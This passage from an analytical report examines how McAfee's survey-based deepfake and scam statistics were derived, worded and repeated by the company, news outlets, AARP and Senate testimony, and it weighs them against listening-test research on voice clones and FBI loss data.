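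Detection errors could add to that effect. McAfee says its detector is 96% accurate. Suppose that means it misjudges 4% of real videos and 4% of fake ones, and that one video in 100 is a deepfake. Among 10,000 videos, it would correctly flag 96 deepfakes and wrongly flag 396 real videos, so about four in five detections would be mistakes. These mistakes would come mostly from whichever site supplied the most videos. McAfee has not published separate error rates for real and fake videos, so the true share of mistakes could be much lower.

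McAfee's telemetry could provide a direct check on the figure of 2.6 deepfakes a day if the company published detections per user and per hour of video. Its announcement gave only YouTube's share of detections.

### Listening tests

Surveys and complaints depend on people recognizing AI when they meet it. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested this ability with recordings of 220 speakers. They cloned each voice with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using only the speaker's first two recordings. They recruited 604 listeners online and divided them between two experiments.

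In the first listening test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same" in only 11% of cases, so listeners were not simply agreeing to everything.

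In the second, 300 people heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were real, but listeners did not know the proportion. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

With these error rates, the number of recordings that people call AI depends little on how many actually are AI. The table shows this for 100 recordings.

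| Actual clones | Clones called AI | Real voices called AI | Total called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 29.3 | 35.4 |
| 50 | 30.4 | 16.3 | 46.7 |
| 90 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 58.0 |

Listeners would report too many clones if fewer than about 45 of the 100 were artificial, and too few if more were. Clones surely make up far less than 45% of the voices an ordinary person hears on the phone. But these listeners had to check for signs of AI, and people do not normally do that on every call. Someone who suspects nothing will behave more like the first group and accept a clone. The same person may start to suspect real recordings after reading about deepfakes, or when a survey asks how many they have seen.

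The experiment differs from a family emergency scam. The listeners did not know the speakers, whereas a mother has heard her daughter's voice for years. But they also heard the clips without a poor phone line or panic. In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell, a retired teacher in Florida, handed over $15,000 after hearing what sounded like her daughter sobbing on the phone about a car accident. She told AARP that nobody could have convinced her it was not her daughter. She believes that scammers cloned the voice from a Facebook post, and she may be right, but a skilled actor who cried through most of the call might have fooled her too. A complaint or survey answer about such a call would record only the victim's belief that the voice was cloned.

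Other tests gave somewhat different results. Barrington and colleagues cited three earlier experiments in which people recognized artificial voices with 70% to 80% accuracy, but those used less advanced cloning methods. AARP cites a 2025 British study in which participants identified AI-generated images and voice clones correctly only 51% of the time, and older adults did worse. Better software could plausibly explain the lower score, but the British study also tested images, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

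McAfee's daily count covers video, and how accurately people spot fake video depends heavily on the material. Barrington and colleagues described studies in which people did only slightly better than chance with videos of someone talking, and another in which they recognized fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. Just over half of the Americans in McAfee's survey were confident that they could spot a deepfake scam. In a University of Michigan poll that AARP cites, only 6% of people aged 50 and over felt very confident about spotting false information made with AI. Part of that gap arises because the Michigan figure covers only older people and counts only those who felt "very" confident, but the experiments support doubt more than confidence.

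McAfee's average of 2.6 deepfake videos a day could therefore be too high or too low. Someone who watched 100 real short videos in a day and wrongly suspected two or three of them would report about that many, and so would someone who saw ten deepfakes and noticed only the two or three least convincing.

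## How McAfee, the press and researchers used the figures

McAfee ran the survey, wrote the report and sells the kind of protection the report recommends. In the advice section, McAfee told readers to invest in online protection and to consider AI tools that detect deepfakes. It already had such a tool to sell, the Deepfake Detector. In August 2024, four months before the survey, ANSA (2024) published McAfee's announcement of the tool for some new Lenovo computers, with a free trial and prices from $9.99 for the first year.

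### Sponsorship and the Scam Detector launch

McAfee announced Scam Detector in January 2025 and promised it for the spring. Help Net Security's *McAfee Scam Detector spots scams across text, email, and video* (2025) covered the announcement and noted that Americans "report receiving 14 scam messages daily". In May, when the product became part of all core plans, McAfee wrote that Americans "face an average of 14 scams each day", which presents people's own estimates as fact.

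In the May release, McAfee attributed the figure of 14 scams a day only to "McAfee's research". In the same release, a footnote gives the month and sample size for another figure, that nearly one in three Americans had fallen victim to an online scam. The company also wrote that falling for one scam can cost an average of $1,500, although most survey respondents who lost money lost $500 or less. Checking every message by hand seems hopeless at 14 scams a day, and McAfee was offering to do it automatically.

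An interest like this can affect which questions a company asks. According to the method note, the survey focused on deepfakes, scam texts and scam emails, and Scam Detector had a component for each. Neither the daily total nor the announced features covered phone calls. McAfee may have asked about the scams it knows best, but its total still covers roughly the same kinds of scams as its product.

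A company's interest in the results can also affect which ones it puts first and which details it leaves out. McAfee led with the average number of deepfakes people see rather than the share who see none, and it gave an average loss without a median.

None of this makes the answers false. Respondents gain nothing when McAfee sells software, and the company published several results that do little to sell a deepfake detector. The most common scams were ordinary fake delivery messages, more than half of Americans felt confident about spotting deepfake scams, and McAfee acknowledged that not all deepfake videos are scams.

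In its May release, McAfee told the stories of three victims and wrote that in every such story Scam Detector "would have flagged the scam before it caused harm". This claim, the boldest in the release, did not come from the survey, and McAfee described no test of it. One of the three victims, a new father, got a convincing phone call from someone posing as the tax authority, then clicked a link and sent $800. The software might have flagged the link, but the call had already persuaded him.

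### The Sumsub figures

McAfee wrote in the report that detected deepfakes "surged tenfold globally in the past year", with a 1,740% increase in North America. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, had published both numbers in November 2023 in *Global Deepfake Incidents Surge Tenfold from 2022 to 2023*.

Sumsub compared 2023 with 2022, so "the past year" was already out of date in January 2025. McAfee went further in its launch post and said that "deepfake scams surged tenfold in 2024". A reader who knew about the tenfold rise Sumsub reported could take this for a second one and conclude that deepfakes had become 100 times as common in two years.

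Sumsub counted deepfakes that it caught during identity checks. Someone opening an account at a cryptocurrency exchange may have to photograph an ID card and film their face, and a fraudster can submit a deepfake of another person instead. Cryptocurrency businesses accounted for 88% of the deepfakes Sumsub detected in 2023, and financial technology companies for another 8%. People scrolling through Facebook don't see these videos, so the rise is not evidence about how many deepfakes they encounter or how many scams target them.

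The rise also started from a very low level. Biometric Update's *Vendor claims deepfake fraud ‘doubles’ in North America* covers an earlier set of Sumsub figures, in which deepfakes went from 0.2% of American fraud cases in 2022 to 2.6% in the first quarter of 2023. That is a 13-fold rise, far more than the doubling in the headline, but 97.4% of cases still involved no deepfake. In Canada the share rose 46-fold, from 0.1% to 4.6%. Better detection or new customers in the cryptocurrency business could also have contributed to these increases, and Sumsub's announcement does not include the number of deepfakes in either year.

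CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*, a primer from a policy research center, also stretches what appears to be the statistic McAfee used. It gives the right years but claims a tenfold increase in "the number of deepfakes online".

### The 500,000 deepfakes

McAfee also wrote that social media users "shared over 500,000 deepfakes in 2023". This number probably began as a forecast. The Star's *Elections colliding with AI boom*, a Reuters article from June 2023, reported an estimate by DeepMedia, a company working on detection tools. DeepMedia expected that about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes "will be shared" on social media worldwide that year. McAfee wrote "over" instead of "about" and presented the number as a count of deepfakes already shared.

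McAfee printed a credit to Sumsub's 2023 report beside the number, but Sumsub's announcement of that report doesn't include it. The credit may be for the tenfold rise cited on the same page.

TRT World's *AI and deepfakes* (2024) put the 2023 total at no fewer than 95,820 deepfake videos, about a fifth of DeepMedia's forecast. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because DeepMedia's also included voice recordings.

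However, the 500,000 figure is hard to reconcile with McAfee's own survey. The United States has roughly 250 million adults, and if they see an average of 2.6 deepfake videos a day, that makes about 237 billion views a year. If there were only 500,000 deepfakes, each would need an average of about 475,000 views from American adults alone. A few deepfakes reach millions of people, but most online videos get very few views. Either far more deepfakes were circulating by December 2024 than DeepMedia had forecast for 2023, which is quite possible, or respondents reported more than they had seen. McAfee printed the two figures on consecutive pages without comparing them.

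### The figure on worry about scams

In the Scamiverse report, McAfee wrote that two-thirds of people worry about scams more "than ever before". The claim appears to come from the company's November 2024 holiday shopping survey, in which 59% of Americans felt more anxious about scams than they had the year before, according to BetaNews' *McAfee reports rise in AI scams and deepfake threats for holiday shoppers*. If both statements rest on the same question, McAfee turned a comparison with the previous year into a comparison with all earlier years.

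### How McAfee's wording changed

McAfee also made stronger claims about its own results over time. In the January launch post, it called all 2.6 daily deepfakes sophisticated scams. On February 27 it published *Data Shows You’ll Encounter A Deepfake Today* (2025), whose headline turns an average into a prediction about every reader.

An average of 2.6 deepfakes a day does not show that a given American will see one today. If 26% of Americans saw ten a day and everyone else saw none, the average would still be 2.6, but nearly three-quarters of people would see none. Older Americans reported seeing fewer, with an average of 1.2 a day among those over 65. Even if everyone in that group were equally likely to encounter deepfakes, about 30% would see none on a given day.

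In the same post, McAfee claimed that more than 80% of people struggle to tell deepfakes from authentic content, but named no source. In its survey, 44% of Americans said they were not confident they could spot a deepfake scam. The 80% figure might still be true, since confident people can be wrong, but the survey does not show it. The post ends with an invitation to download McAfee+.

Two months later, McAfee's *This Week in Scams* (April 25, 2025), which also recommended the company's Scam Detector, gave the figure without mentioning the survey: "McAfee researchers estimate the average American sees three deepfakes per day". In fact, survey respondents made the estimates and McAfee averaged them. Readers could easily think that analysts had measured the number with the company's detection software, which would be much better evidence. Rounding 2.6 up to three also raised the figure by 15%.

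McAfee's claim about how easy it is to make a deepfake changed similarly. Its testers had needed $5, ten minutes of setup and a powerful computer to look like famous film actors. According to the launch post, a convincing video "of anyone: your mom, your boss, or even your child" could be made in "under 10 minutes". The test did not establish that, since the only evidence McAfee offered about private individuals was one tester's remark, without details, about imitating a best friend.

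The report quotes Steve Grobman, McAfee's chief technology officer, as saying that the research shows "most people are seeing more of these than ever". McAfee published no survey answers on whether people were seeing more deepfakes than before, and Sumsub's identity checks cannot supply that evidence. The claim is plausible given how cheap the tools had become, but the survey is not evidence for it.

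McAfee has also properly attributed the figure to its survey. In the 2026 edition, it introduced the figure of three deepfakes a day with the words "According to our survey findings".

### Press coverage

Technology and trade outlets covered the results mostly as product news. Help Net Security kept the word "report" when giving the figure of 14 daily messages, but it repeated the press release's version of the 59% figure, which has a 12-month limit that McAfee's report doesn't include. Much of the article reads like advertising, and it calls Scam Detector a "must-have product".

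SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that two-thirds of Australians had "either fallen victim to scams themselves or know someone who has", which covers both parts of the survey question. McAfee was less careful in its launch post, where it described the worldwide 59% as people who know a victim.

When McAfee added Scam Detector to its core plans in May, PhoneArena wrote that YouTube accounted for most "deepfake scam detections". McAfee had written only "deepfake detections", which could include parodies as well as scams.

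The March-April 2026 *AARP Bulletin* brought the 2.6 figure to a much wider audience. It described the daily videos as "scams featuring fake images of celebrities, politicians and other trusted public figures". The report makes a weaker claim, but McAfee had made the same mistake in its launch post more than a year earlier, so AARP may have copied it from there.

AARP named McAfee and called it a computer-security company, which gives attentive readers a reason to be wary of the source. But it did not mention a survey, so readers may well assume that McAfee's software counted the deepfakes. AARP also used the average for all adults, although its readers are mostly older. McAfee had reported 1.2 deepfakes a day for people over 65, less than half that average.

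The web version, AARP's *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?*, omits the McAfee sentence. AARP also cut another security company's statistic on phishing emails and the result of a British study of deepfake detection, so it may have wanted a shorter article rather than doubted McAfee's number.

Other companies also supply the press with such figures. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, from October 29, 2026, opens with a statistic from the company Doppel that fewer than 10% of people can recognize an audio deepfake. CBS News usefully qualified it with "By one measure". In tests by Barrington and colleagues, listeners correctly identified about 61% of cloned voices. Both numbers can be right, because the first is a share of people and the second a share of recordings, but a reader would need to know how well someone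 had to do to count as able to recognize a deepfake.

### Testimony to Congress

On July 29, 2026, the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging held a hearing on deepfakes, chatbots and fraud against older people. In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, Ferraro (2026), a lawyer and former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, used several statistics from other companies but none from McAfee's survey. He cited an estimate by Resemble AI, a company that specializes in deepfake detection, that deepfake-enabled fraud cost more than $200 million in the first quarter of 2025. McAfee had used the same estimate in its April post, directly before the figure of three deepfakes a day.

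Another came from a late-2024 survey by Hiya, which sells protection against unwanted calls. It found that 26% of people in the United Kingdom had received a call with a cloned voice in the past 12 months, and that 35% of those had lost money. This implies that about 9% of the population lost money to cloned voices in a year. In McAfee's 2023 survey, only 8% of British adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam at all. Gallup found that 6% of Americans lost money to scams of every kind in 2025. The countries and dates differ, but Hiya's result looks far too high, so it would not give senators better evidence than McAfee's survey.

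Ferraro noted that the Federal Trade Commission does not separate out investment scams that use deepfakes. Gaps like this help explain why companies' figures appeal to people writing speeches or articles. The individual cases in the testimony are stronger evidence that deepfake fraud can cause harm, though they don't show how often it happens. In one, an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and others, then sent the equivalent of $25.6 million in 15 transactions.

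*The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), written testimony for the same hearing, relied mainly on public agencies and nonprofit groups to describe the scale of scams. Winters, of the Consumer Federation of America, argued that losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available. He cited losses reported to the FBI of $3.5 billion in 2019, $6.9 billion in 2021, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $20.87 billion in 2025. These losses rose by 97%, 81% and 67% in successive two-year periods. The dollar increase grew each time, but percentage growth was fastest before ChatGPT existed. AI may well have added to the later losses, but these totals cannot show by how much.
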